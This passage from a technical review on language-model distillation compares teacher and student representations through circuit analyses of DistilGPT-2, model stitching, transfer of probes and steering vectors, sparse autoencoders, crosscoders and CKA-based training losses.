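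The contrast is not quite a fair test of CKA, though, because the CKA scores come from vectors averaged over whole stories, while the name task depends on the single vector at the last token of an unusual kind of sentence. CKA computed from that vector on the name prompts might well have been low.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka located the difference by multiplying each component's output by the unembedding to measure how much it adds directly to the right answer's score. In the name task, GPT-2's layer 9 adds 2.74 to the logit difference, while the largest contribution from any layer of the student is 0.017. In the year task, the largest contribution comes from layer 9 in the teacher and layer 4 in the student. Student head 4.1 and teacher head 9.1 also have similar attention weights over the prompt, with an average correlation of 0.945.

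Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the comparison of years moved from layer 9 in the teacher to layer 4 in the student, and that a circuit survives distillation if the student has enough layers for its steps. But the correlation of 0.945 is less remarkable because most heads in the student clearly resemble some head in the teacher. Across all pairs of heads with the same number in matched layers, the weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.894, although cosine similarity and correlation are different measures.

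The study also did not patch head 4.1. It patched heads 0.1 and 1.5, which pass on the first year's digits. Patching them gave scores of 0.61 and 0.56 in the teacher and 0.52 and 0.47 in the student, with the same denominator for both models. The first stage of the circuit therefore works in the student, but the evidence for the comparison stage is only correlational.

### Continuing a sequence of numbers

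Haskins and Adams intervene on the same head in a related task. Their prompts contain four rising numbers among filler words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2.", and the model has to produce the next number. Both models can do this, with logit differences of 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2.

Each model's circuit consists of the components whose removal, in layer-by-layer ablation, lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. These circuits account for most of each model's performance. Ablating everything outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by only 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student, while ablating only the circuit lowered it below zero in both.

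They then matched the parts of the two circuits. For heads, they compared attention weights by eye and checked the roles with patching and linear probes. For MLPs, they took the three largest principal components of each MLP's output and averaged the cosines between them. Three roles had a counterpart in the student, and ablating the student's head always did more damage:

| Role of the head | Teacher head | Loss when ablated | Student head | Loss when ablated |
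|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers in the text | 4.4 | 33% | 2.4 | 88% |
| Moves them to the last token | 7.11 | 42% | 3.11 | 73% |
| Produces the next number | 9.1 | 35% | 4.1 | 78% |

The last row contains the same two heads that Faumi and Sumanathilaka matched on years. Ablation shows that the student depends on head 4.1, at least for counting. The student's head is also more specialised than the teacher's. When Haskins and Adams converted each head's output directly into token scores, the right next number was among the top five for 97% of prompts in the student and 87% in the teacher. The last number in the prompt, a wrong answer, was among the top five for 4% of prompts in the student and 59% in the teacher.

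Some functions seem to have merged in the student. Its MLP 4 resembles both teacher MLP 9 (cosine similarity 0.63) and teacher MLP 10 (0.69), and all three help compute the next number. The student has no counterpart to teacher head 1.5, which mainly encodes the previous number, or to teacher MLP 8, which slightly favours repeating the last number. Haskins and Adams interpret the loss of MLP 8 as a sign that distillation filters out unhelpful behaviour.

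Their most general finding is that students rely more on single components. They repeated the ablations on BERT and DistilBERT, and on Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron, a 4-billion-parameter student with 16 of the teacher's 32 layers. Averaged over all components, ablating one lowered performance on the number task by this much:

| Pair | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.1% | 12.2% |
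| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron | 0.8% | 2.2% |

Two arithmetic effects explain much of the student's larger average loss. If a student does the same work with half as many components, each component does twice as much of it on average. The same drop in logit difference is also a larger percentage when the starting difference is smaller, and GPT-2's starting difference was about 1.6 times DistilGPT-2's on these prompts. Together, they would make the student's average percentage loss about three times the teacher's, and the measured ratio is four. Haskins and Adams suggest that such students may also perform worse on unfamiliar text, which is plausible, but their ablations do not test it.

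The drop in performance after ablating a single head in GPT-2 can also underestimate how much the intact model uses that head, because backup heads take over part of its role when it fails.

### The influence-weighted alignment score

Matching heads by hand takes too long for large models, so Haskins and Adams propose an automatic score. They present it partly as a way to choose among students that perform about equally well, which is the purpose of this comparison of representations.

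The first step gives each component c an influence I(c) between 0 and 1. This is the fall in the logit difference when c is ablated, divided by the largest such fall in the same model, with negative values set to zero. The second step pairs each teacher component c with the student component c′ of the same kind that resembles it most. Their similarity S(c, c′) is the cosine between average outputs for heads, and the cosine between principal components described above for MLPs. The alignment score is then

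A = (1/N) Σ S(c, c′) × (1 − |I(c) − I(c′)|), summing over all N teacher components

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.5 contributes 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Despite its name, the score does not give influential components more weight. GPT-2 has 156 components, and most of them hardly affect any one task. If six components were responsible for nearly all of GPT-2's performance on a task but had no counterpart in the student, they would contribute 0. The score would still be 0.93 if the other 150 contributed 0.97 each.

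In the published results, the score also falls only slightly on tasks the student fails. The score for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 is 0.945 on sequences of digits, which both models can continue. It is 0.940 when the numbers are written as words and 0.918 on the name task, and DistilGPT-2 fails both of these, with logit differences of −1.64 and −0.29. Haskins and Adams argue that the score measures internal computation, which performance gaps can misrepresent. But a measure of the computation behind a task should fall sharply when the student cannot do the task.

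The level of the score is also hard to interpret. GPT-2 and DistilBERT score 0.765, even though they are not teacher and student and have different types of architecture. The score also depends on the number of prompts. On digits, the GPT-2 pair scores 0.945 with 384 prompts and 0.865 with 100, a larger difference than the one between the GPT-2 pair's 0.945 and the BERT pair's 0.887. However, the three pairs kept the same order, with Llama first and BERT last, under every variant of the matching and scaling that Haskins and Adams tried.

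Multiplying each term by I(c) and dividing by the sum of the influences instead of by N would fix the main problem. In the example with six missing components, the score would then be close to 0. Anyone using the score to choose a student should also compute it for an unrelated model of the same size, to see how much higher the candidates score.

### Heads that the student inherited

The two studies agree that DistilGPT-2 cannot do the name task, that it handles numbers fairly well, and that its head 4.1 corresponds to the teacher's 9.1. They disagree about how much of the name circuit the student keeps. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no student head that gives extra weight to the right name. In a supplementary study of the same task, Haskins and Adams found a head that detects the previous token almost exactly as in the teacher, and weak versions of an induction head (which helps detect the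 repeated name) and a name mover.

The way DistilGPT-2 began probably explains both the agreement and the disagreement. *Distil*, a public copy of Hugging Face's distillation code, includes a script that prepares a student from GPT-2. It copies teacher layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 into student layers 0 to 5. Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models*, give the same six layers for DistilBERT. If Hugging Face used this script for DistilGPT-2, student head 4.1 started as an exact copy of teacher head 9.1. Most of the other matches follow the same pattern:

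| Role | Teacher head | Matching student head | Teacher head copied to that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | 4.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Moves numbers | 7.11 | 3.11 | 7.11 |
| Next number, later year | 9.1 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Previous token | 4.11 | 2.11 | 4.11 |
| Induction | 5.5 | 3.10 | 7.10, also an induction head |
| Name mover | 9.9 | 5.2 | 11.2, also a name mover |
| Duplicate token | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

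In four of the seven rows, the student head is a copy of the teacher head it is matched with. A student head picked at random would have a 1 in 72 chance of being that copy. In two more rows, the student head is a copy of another teacher head that Faumi and Sumanathilaka list under the same role. The parts that Haskins and Adams found missing, head 1.5 and MLP 8, are in layers that the script never copies, so the student never had them.

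The CKA scores have the same problem. Faumi and Sumanathilaka list the teacher and student layers paired in their proportional matching as 0–0, 2–1, 4–2, 7–3, 9–4 and 11–5, so each student layer is compared with the teacher layer it was copied from. The average of 0.921 may mostly measure how little training changed the copied weights.

Copying also undermines the explanation based on depth. Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat the 19 heads of the name circuit in layers 6 to 11 as absent from the student. But 11 of those heads are in layers 7, 9 and 11, so the student would have started with copies of them, including three of the five name movers. The study patched the student heads with the same numbers as the teacher's seven early heads, and only the two in layer 0 are copies of those heads. The weak effects of the other five therefore reveal little about the circuit. A better test would be to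 patch student heads 4.6, 4.9 and 5.2, which began as copies of name movers. The student may fail because removing half the layers broke the connections between the circuit's stages, and later training never restored them.

Some findings do not fit this account. Student head 1.5 passes on the year's digits much as teacher head 1.5 does, even though teacher layer 1 was not copied. That student head would have started as a copy of teacher head 2.5, whose role neither study reports. The greater specialisation of head 4.1 and the similarity of student MLP 4 to teacher MLP 10 also suggest that training changed the copied parts. In DistilBERT, the heads that detect and move numbers are not copies of the teacher heads they match.

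All three students in the study by Haskins and Adams inherited their teachers' weights, including Minitron, the student in the larger pair, which consists of layers taken from its teacher. This matters a great deal for claims about distillation in general, because many students are narrower than their teachers or start from random weights. Someone who only wants to know whether a result about GPT-2 also holds for DistilGPT-2 can ignore it.

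### Separating copied weights from distillation

Training four six-layer students, each with several random seeds, would separate the two explanations. Two would start from copied layers and two from random weights. In each pair, one student would learn from the teacher's probabilities and the other only from the text. All four would see the same text for the same number of steps, then take the same CKA, name, year and patching tests.

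If the copied student that never saw the teacher's probabilities also has a working version of head 9.1, distillation was not needed to preserve it. If students with random starting weights develop such a head only when they learn from the teacher, distillation can transfer a mechanism. The head could be anywhere in these students, so the search has to cover all 72 heads, and the student trained only on text shows how close a match the search finds by chance. Cosines between raw outputs would not work because the models would not share axes, but attention weights and ablation effects would still be comparable.

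In *The Privileged Students*, Wibowo, Solorio and Aji (2024) used this design to study performance. They trained six-layer students of two multilingual models on three language tasks and averaged the F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100). The teachers averaged 79.2.

| Starting weights | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| Copied from the teacher | 73.4 | 75.3 |

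Copying weights added 15 to 16 points, and distillation added 2 to 3. This gap overstates the value of copying for a model like DistilGPT-2, because the students that started from random weights were trained only on the task data. But copying also helped DistilBERT, which did have general language training. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) found in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* that starting the model from random weights lowered its score on a standard set of language tasks by 3.7 points, while removing the distillation loss lowered it by 3.0.

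Li and colleagues have already built one of the four students for GPT-2. They copied six of GPT-2's layers and trained the resulting model on half of OpenWebText without distillation. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 45.19, against 45.26 for DistilGPT-2, although DistilGPT-2 did somewhat better after both models were trained further on such text. Li and colleagues did not examine the circuits.

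One of their models would be especially informative because it started from layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and so never contained head 9.1. If a student that started from those layers developed a similar head when trained on GPT-2's probabilities, but not when trained on text alone, copied weights could not explain the head. Training the version without distillation took 35 hours on eight graphics cards.

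## Translating one model's representations into another's

Finding a circuit takes a lot of work and covers only one task. For a broader test, researchers can convert one model's vectors into another model's coordinates and check whether the second model can use them. If a teacher's later layers make good predictions from a student's converted vectors, the two models seem to represent text in compatible ways. However, a flexible conversion can make unrelated models look compatible too.

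### Stitching two networks together

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced this test, called model stitching, for image networks in 2015. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, developed it into a general way of comparing networks:

1. Choose a layer in model A and a layer in model B.
2. Keep A's layers up to that point and B's layers after it, and join them with a small trainable map, usually an affine one.
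3. Fit the map while leaving all the weights of A and B unchanged.
4. Divide the accuracy of the combined network by B's own accuracy. A result of 1 means that B's later layers lost nothing by working from A's vectors.

Researchers commonly fit the map in one of two ways. Direct matching brings A's converted vectors as close as possible to B's vectors for the same inputs. This uses the same calculation as the learned projection described earlier, but the researcher then runs the rest of B on the converted vectors. Task loss matching adjusts the map to make the combined network give the right answers, or the same answers as B.

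Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Task loss matching usually came close to B's accuracy and reached 80% of it at worst. Direct matching did clearly worse, and its accuracy collapsed at several layers. At later layers, a map limited to rotations and reflections did as well as direct matching with any linear map. Pairs that stitched together well could still have different CKA scores.

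### Maps that create the agreement

Task loss matching may succeed more because of the map than because the networks are similar. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten copies each of two image classifiers, ResNet-18 (eight blocks of layers) and ViT-Ti (a small Transformer with twelve). They stitched every block to every other, within a network and between copies. A sensible measure should rate a block as most similar to itself within a network and to its counterpart in another copy, which is the test that first made CKA popular. The table shows how often each method did so.

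| Method | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, between copies | Transformer, between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 13% | 8% | 13% | 8% |

Task loss matching often rated a block as more similar to another block of the same network than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity found that the trained map tended to produce vectors unlike any that B computes from real images. A detector could often separate them perfectly from B's normal vectors, yet B's later layers still produced correct answers from them. Direct matching mostly avoids this problem because its targets are B's own vectors, but between copies of the small Transformer, direct matching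 judged by accuracy was barely better than guessing.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together two networks that had nothing relevant in common, one trained to classify plain patches of colour and the other to read grey handwritten digits. They gave the combined network only patches of colour and assigned one digit to each colour as the right answer. It scored 100%, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on real digits. Even random vectors worked, as long as they formed one cluster per class.

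This is easy with only ten classes. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a linear map can send ten cluster centres almost anywhere, and it only has to send each one to a place that the digit network labels correctly.

Direct matching can also give misleading results if the researcher uses too narrow a set of texts. In the football team and bank example, student B represents only tone, as 1 for praise and −1 for criticism. Suppose the researcher fits and tests the map only on praise of the team, (3, 1) in the teacher, and criticism of the bank, (−3, −1). Multiplying student B's number by (3, 1) reproduces both teacher vectors exactly, even though student B has no information about topic. The error appears only when the researcher tests the other two texts. For example, the map sends criticism of the team to (−3, −1), the teacher's vector for criticism of the bank.

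A researcher can guard against such false matches by testing on varied texts that were not used for fitting and by restricting the map. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also suggests stitching from a network with random weights to see how much the map can achieve without any learned representation. The paper proves that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching.

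Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, change the training data instead. For every training image, they start from random noise and search for an image that A represents almost identically. They then fit the stitch on these generated images, using B's responses as targets. If A relies on colour and B on shape, a generated image probably has the right colour but no recognisable digit, so B's response is a poor target and the stitch fails on real images. This reduced the false matches that Smith and colleagues had reported. The search relies on small changes to pixels, so it would be harder with text, which consists of discrete tokens.

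Researchers also disagree about what a failed stitch means. Balogh and Jelasity consider it good evidence that two representations differ, because task loss matching is so permissive. Smith and colleagues reply that training may have failed to find a map that works.

### Stitching language models

False matches are harder to produce in language models, because a model that predicts ordinary text has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined small and large models from the same family. They fitted two affine maps together, U from the small model's vectors a to the large model's vectors b, and D in the opposite direction, by minimising the average over tokens of

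‖U(a) − b‖² + ‖D(b) − a‖² + ‖D(U(a)) − a‖² + ‖U(D(b)) − b‖²

This is direct matching, with two extra terms that make each map roughly undo the other. The researchers trained the maps on 180,000 passages from OpenWebText and measured the loss on 1,000 others. They picked a layer in the small model, usually near the middle, and paired it with the layer of the large model that had the highest SVCCA score. The table gives the average loss per token, where lower is better.

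| Models | Small model | Large model | Small model's first part, large model's last part | Large model's first part, small model's last part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The best result is for GPT-2, where the first part of the small model, joined to the last part of the medium one, predicts text about as well as the whole small model. Each of the other five combinations predicts text worse than either of its two models alone. Chen and colleagues describe the losses as close to those of the original models, but a small rise in loss can mean a large rise in perplexity. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28, which raises perplexity from about 11 to 27.

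Converting the large model's vectors to the small model's width and back raised GPT-2 medium's loss only from 2.77 to 2.81. This is weak evidence that the two models' representations are similar, because the calculation uses none of the small model's layers. It mainly shows that the large model's vectors can be compressed with little harm to its predictions.

A stitch from an untrained network would be a useful baseline. A token's vector in the middle of a model still includes the token's embedding, and a map could use that embedding to make simple predictions, such as "York" after "New", even if the layers before the join contributed nothing.

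### Carrying probes and steering vectors across

A safety researcher may need only a probe or steering vector that works in both models, rather than a stitched model. Probes and steering vectors need different conversions. If B's vectors are approximately Mh + c, where h is A's vector for the same text, then adding a steering vector δ in A corresponds to adding Mδ in B. A probe on A with weights w needs a separate map from B back to A. If that map has the matrix N, the probe's weights on B are Nᵀw, by the same reasoning as for models with equal outputs.

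Steering vectors and probe weights can scale very differently in translation. If a student's tone coordinate is always ten times its teacher's, a steering vector of length 1 along the teacher's tone axis becomes one of length 10 in the student, while a probe weight of 1 on that coordinate becomes 0.1.

Chen and colleagues tested steering vectors that make a model answer in another language. For each of 20 languages, they subtracted the average vector for English text from the average for its translation, using 100 pairs from European Parliament proceedings. They then transferred these vectors between the two Gemma models and counted how many answers to 163 prompts were in the intended language.

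| Language | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Average of all 20 | 32% | 22% | 54% | 29% |

Steering transferred almost perfectly for German and failed for Czech. This difference is not visible in the large model's averages, partly because its own vectors work badly for several languages, including French, where the small model's vector is far better. Transfer was generally better for languages more common in OpenWebText, the text used to fit the maps. This is probably because a map fitted mostly on English has little information about directions that matter only in Czech. Vectors for following formatting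 instructions also transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because OpenWebText lacks the special tokens that structure a chat. Anyone moving a safety-related vector should therefore include relevant text when fitting the map.

Probes did better in their experiments with Pythia. Across eight classification tasks, probes trained on the 70-million-parameter model and applied to converted vectors from the 160-million-parameter model were, on average, about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Probes built from a few selected features transferred poorly on two of the tasks, which concerned programming code and language.

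Other work has moved steering vectors between models much further apart in size. *VERS* (2026) describes a method for shortening the output of reasoning models, using a direction learned on Qwen3-1.7B that reduces expressions of doubt. It reports that the direction, carried over by a linear map, reduced both doubt and length in every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to one with 235 billion parameters, when the steering strength was tuned separately for each model. The direction transferred even though much of the representation did not. The method also trains one network to explain the small model's vectors in words and another to rebuild the vectors from the explanations. The rebuilt vectors accounted for 63% of the variance in the small model but only 33% to 39% in the larger ones.

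*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* proposes an explanation for such results, which is that models with the same tokenizer and training data draw on one universal set of features, and each model's vectors are a linear projection of that larger feature space. A linear map could then convert one model's vectors into another's. However, a narrower model must leave out some of the information in the larger space, and no map can restore it.

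Success with probes does not guarantee success with steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They examined a family of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference between the average vectors of, say, true and false answers, and Σ is the covariance within each group. When λ is very large, w points along Δ. When λ is small, w gives less weight to dimensions in which vectors from the same group vary a lot. For example, if Δ is (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 9, the direction shifts from (1, 1) towards (1, 0.11).

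For both truthfulness and sentiment, directions closer to Δ steered the model better than the direction that best detected the concept. To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each so that they all changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

They then transferred directions between the models using maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 cases, but the evidence for a general difference is weak because nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive under the criteria they had set in advance. These models come from different developers, so directions might transfer better between a teacher and its own student.

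Tests of a transferred vector also need controls, since pushing a model's activations far in almost any direction changes its output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses good ones. It fits a rotation between two models on some concepts and tests it on others. It then compares each transferred vector with the target model's own vector, a random direction, and a vector transferred by a rotation fitted on wrongly paired concepts.

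### Putting teacher blocks back into a student

If a student has the same width and axes as its teacher, a researcher can join the two without any map. Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation*, use this to build models of intermediate size from one student and its teacher:

1. Divide the teacher's layers into consecutive blocks, usually of two layers.
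2. Build a student with one layer per block, each a copy of the first layer in its block.
3. Train the student to predict text, to match the teacher's probabilities, and to keep the output of each layer close in angle to the output of the corresponding teacher block.
4. Replace student layers with their full teacher blocks, one after another, with no further training.

Kangaslahti and colleagues made a student with 2.7 billion parameters from Qwen3-4B, which has 4.4 billion by the paper's count, and trained it on 2.1 billion tokens. As they put teacher blocks back into the student, performance rose fairly smoothly from the student's level to the teacher's. These hybrids did much better than models of the same size made by only deleting teacher layers. They also roughly matched models that the researchers distilled separately at each size, and did better at the larger sizes. With Pythia, the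 separately distilled models were better than the hybrids at every size. The researchers suspect this is because they distilled on the text Pythia originally learned from, whereas the same text was probably worse than Qwen's original training data.

The swap works only if each student layer does roughly the same job as its whole teacher block. Suppose a student layer replaces teacher layers 5 and 6. The student's next layer was trained on that layer's output, so if layers 5 and 6 take its place, they have to produce similar output. They also need suitable input from the layers before them. No trained map corrects a mismatch at either end, so a successful swap avoids the main objection to stitching.

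Putting teacher blocks back into a student that started from random weights barely improved it, even though its training was the same, including the term that aligns its layers. Students that began as copies still produced working hybrids when they were trained only to predict text. Starting from a copy is therefore central here, as it was for the circuits in DistilGPT-2. The method also worked with DistilBERT and, less smoothly, with DistilGPT-2, neither of which had a term aligning every layer.

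Kangaslahti and colleagues also found that the cosine similarity between a student layer's output and its teacher block's output was related to how the swap affected performance. In a student that kept every fourth layer of Qwen3-4B, layers 2 and 3 had low cosine similarity to their blocks. When the researchers made swaps backwards from the last layer, each one improved the model until they reached these two, where performance fell before rising again. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first two teacher layers produce very different vectors, and merging them into one student layer left most of the student poorly aligned. Keeping both layers raised the cosine similarities and gave better hybrids.

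They then used cosine similarity to choose which layers to copy. This produced fairly smooth results even with a student of 505 million parameters, less than an eighth of the teacher's size. This success is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, although choosing layers this way also changed which teacher layers the student contained. Cosine similarity is suitable here because the swap uses the vectors as they are. The swap cannot be done with a student narrower than its teacher.

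A developer with several students of the same width as the teacher could find where each student differs from the teacher by replacing one student layer at a time with the teacher's, which would take little compute. The hybrid's overall performance is less informative because it improves as more of the model comes from the teacher.

### Matching features with sparse autoencoders

A map between whole vectors does not show which concepts two models share. Researchers can look for shared concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's vector as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Each direction, called a feature, ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as food or the last comma in a list.

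Researchers can train one autoencoder for each model, run both on the same texts, and pair each feature in one model with the most correlated feature in the other. Michael Lan and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to argue that language models share many features. But an unmatched feature is hard to interpret, because autoencoders are not fully reproducible. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data, with different random seeds, shared only about 30% of their features in one case. Researchers comparing a teacher with a student should therefore first compare two autoencoders trained on the teacher. They should also repeat the matching with shuffled texts, because picking the highest correlation can produce matches by chance.

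To avoid training a second autoencoder, Chen and colleagues convert the large model's vectors to the small model's space, apply the small model's autoencoder, and convert the result back. Because the maps are affine, these three steps amount to a new autoencoder for the large model. It explained much less of the variance than the original did in the small model: 48% compared with 83% for Pythia, 61% compared with 89% for GPT-2, and 58% compared with 79% for Gemma. Some loss is unavoidable because the features can cover only as many dimensions as the small model has. Training that started from the converted autoencoder still reached high levels of explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

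Chen and colleagues then looked at which features transferred. For each of many sentences, another language model wrote five versions with the same grammar but unrelated content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They counted features active in every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific concepts. But structural features are also active more often, so fitting the map favours them.

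### Crosscoders and distilled reasoning models

A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models at once, so there is nothing to match afterwards. It reads both models' vectors for the same token, computes one activity fₖ for each feature k, and uses these activities to rebuild both vectors. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, Aₖ and Bₖ. Training minimises

‖a − a′‖² + ‖b − b′‖² + Σₖ fₖ(‖Aₖ‖ + ‖Bₖ‖)

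where a′ and b′ are the rebuilt vectors. The last term keeps the number of active features small. The ratio ‖Bₖ‖/(‖Aₖ‖ + ‖Bₖ‖) then shows where a feature belongs. It is 0.5 for a feature equally strong in both models, close to 0 for one found only in A, and close to 1 for one found only in B.

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) used crosscoders to compare three distilled Qwen models with the Qwen models they started from. The distilled models had 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and had learned to reason from text written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, half from R1's reasoning and half from general text.

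Most features were about equally strong in both models. Features specific to the distilled models included one for self-correction, which was often active around the word "wait", and one for checking a calculation. The average ratio was highest for the 14-billion-parameter model, which may mean that larger distilled models develop more features of their own.

Removing such features sharply lowered the distilled models' scores for words like "wait" and "therefore", but hardly affected the original models. Part of this contrast comes from how Baek and Tegmark selected the features. They removed only those with a ratio above 0.5, which by definition have longer directions in the distilled model, so removing them changes its vectors more.

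Steering gives more direct evidence that the features affect reasoning. When a distilled model was asked for the next number after 1, 2, 3, it wrote 289 words and answered 6. With the self-correction feature added, it wrote 970 words, repeatedly questioned itself and chose 4. Adding a feature for deduction shortened the solution of three simultaneous equations from 842 words to 461 without changing the answer. These are single examples, so they do not show how steering affects accuracy in general.

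The study compares each distilled model with the same model before distillation, not with its teacher, R1. This shows what training on R1's text added, but R1 might produce the same reasoning with quite different features. A comparison with R1 would need a crosscoder for both models and a way to align their tokens, because they use different tokenizers.

Crosscoders can also make shared features look specific to one model. Suppose a feature with an activity of 1 should add a vector of length 2 in the distilled model and 0.4 in the original. For a true length c, training with the formula above gives the length d that minimises (c − d)² + d, which is c − 0.5, or 0 if c is below 0.5. The lengths become 1.5 and 0, so the feature appears to belong to the distilled model alone. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues described this artefact in 2025, along with a related one in which a crosscoder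 represents the same concept with different features for each model. They found that both were much less common when training fixed the number of active features instead of penalising their strength.

The formula allows the two models to have different widths. Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken (2026) applied crosscoders to models with different architectures, and reserved some features for each model in advance to make real differences easier to find. This kind of crosscoder is better suited to comparing a teacher with its student.

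### Exchanging one piece of information

Stitching replaces a whole vector, so a good result does not show which information the second model used. *Model Alignment Search* replaces only the information about one variable, such as the number of items counted so far. For each model, it learns an invertible linear map that gathers this information into a few shared coordinates. Suppose model A has counted three items and model B has counted five. The researcher replaces B's values for those coordinates with A's, converts the vector back to B's original coordinates, and lets B continue. If the two models represent the count in compatible ways, B should behave as if it had counted three.

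It is harder for a false match to succeed here than in ordinary stitching, because B has to give the answer that fits the exchanged value while the rest of its vector stays the same. The maps still learn from behaviour, so the researcher has to test them on combinations not used to fit them. The researcher also has to name the variable beforehand, which is easy for counting but much harder for whatever distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one.

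## Training students to match the teacher's representations

Training experiments can test whether resembling the teacher makes a student better, and they do so more directly than comparisons of finished models. The developer adds a term to the distillation loss that penalises differences between the two models' internal vectors, then compares the student with one trained without that term.

FitNets (Romero and colleagues, 2015) trained students to match the teacher's representations in image networks, and work on small BERT models soon adopted the idea. Aguilar and colleagues and DistilBERT used the cosine of the angle between student and teacher vectors, which requires the vectors to have equal widths and shared axes. TinyBERT (Jiao and colleagues, 2020) allowed narrower students by training a projection W along with the student and penalising ‖H_S W − H_T‖², where H_S and H_T hold the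 student's and teacher's vectors for the same tokens. As in stitching, however, the projection can compensate for part of the mismatch.

### CKA as a training loss

Dasgupta and Cohn (2025), in *Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching*, replaced the projection with CKA, which works at any width. Their loss for a pair of layers is

L = 1 − √CKA(H_S, H_T)

They apply it at every student layer and add it to the KL divergence. If the student has fewer layers than the teacher, they use evenly spaced teacher layers as targets. Most of their students also learn to predict the text. One training batch contains too little text for a stable CKA, so they add up the covariance matrices from several batches before computing the score. They treat the vectors as centred because a layer normalisation step comes just before. But that step subtracts each vector's mean over its own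 coordinates, while CKA requires subtracting each coordinate's mean over the texts, so the trained quantity may differ somewhat from standard CKA.

The table shows results for summarising news articles with students of BART and for translating English into Romanian with students of its multilingual version, mBART. Both scores measure overlap with a reference text, and higher is better. The BART teacher scored 36.5 and the mBART teacher scored 27.0.

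| Task | Student's parameters | Compression | No hidden-layer loss | Projection | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 239 million | 1.8× | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| Summaries | 140 million | 3.1× | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Summaries | 100 million | 4.4× | 29.2 | 28.2 | 31.0 |
| Summaries | 80 million | 5.5× | 27.4 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 300 million | 2.0× | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
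| Translation | 217 million | 2.8× | 21.6 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Translation | 173 million | 3.5× | 19.8 | 17.9 | 22.3 |
| Translation | 122 million | 5.0× | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.7 |

CKA improved every student, and the smallest students improved the most. The projection either didn't help or did harm when the student had less than about a third of the teacher's parameters. The pattern was the same with a much larger teacher, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5. With a student one twentieth the size of that teacher, CKA raised the score for translation into Spanish from 25.3 to 27.2.

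Part of the benefit seems to come from easier training. The smallest mBART student and all the Flan-T5 students failed to converge with the projection. Even with CKA, two of the four Flan-T5 students converged only when they started from the weights of another trained student. BERT students also matched their teacher's outputs more closely, with a lower KL divergence, when the hidden-layer loss used CKA instead of the projection.

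### Procrustes distance and the argument against CKA

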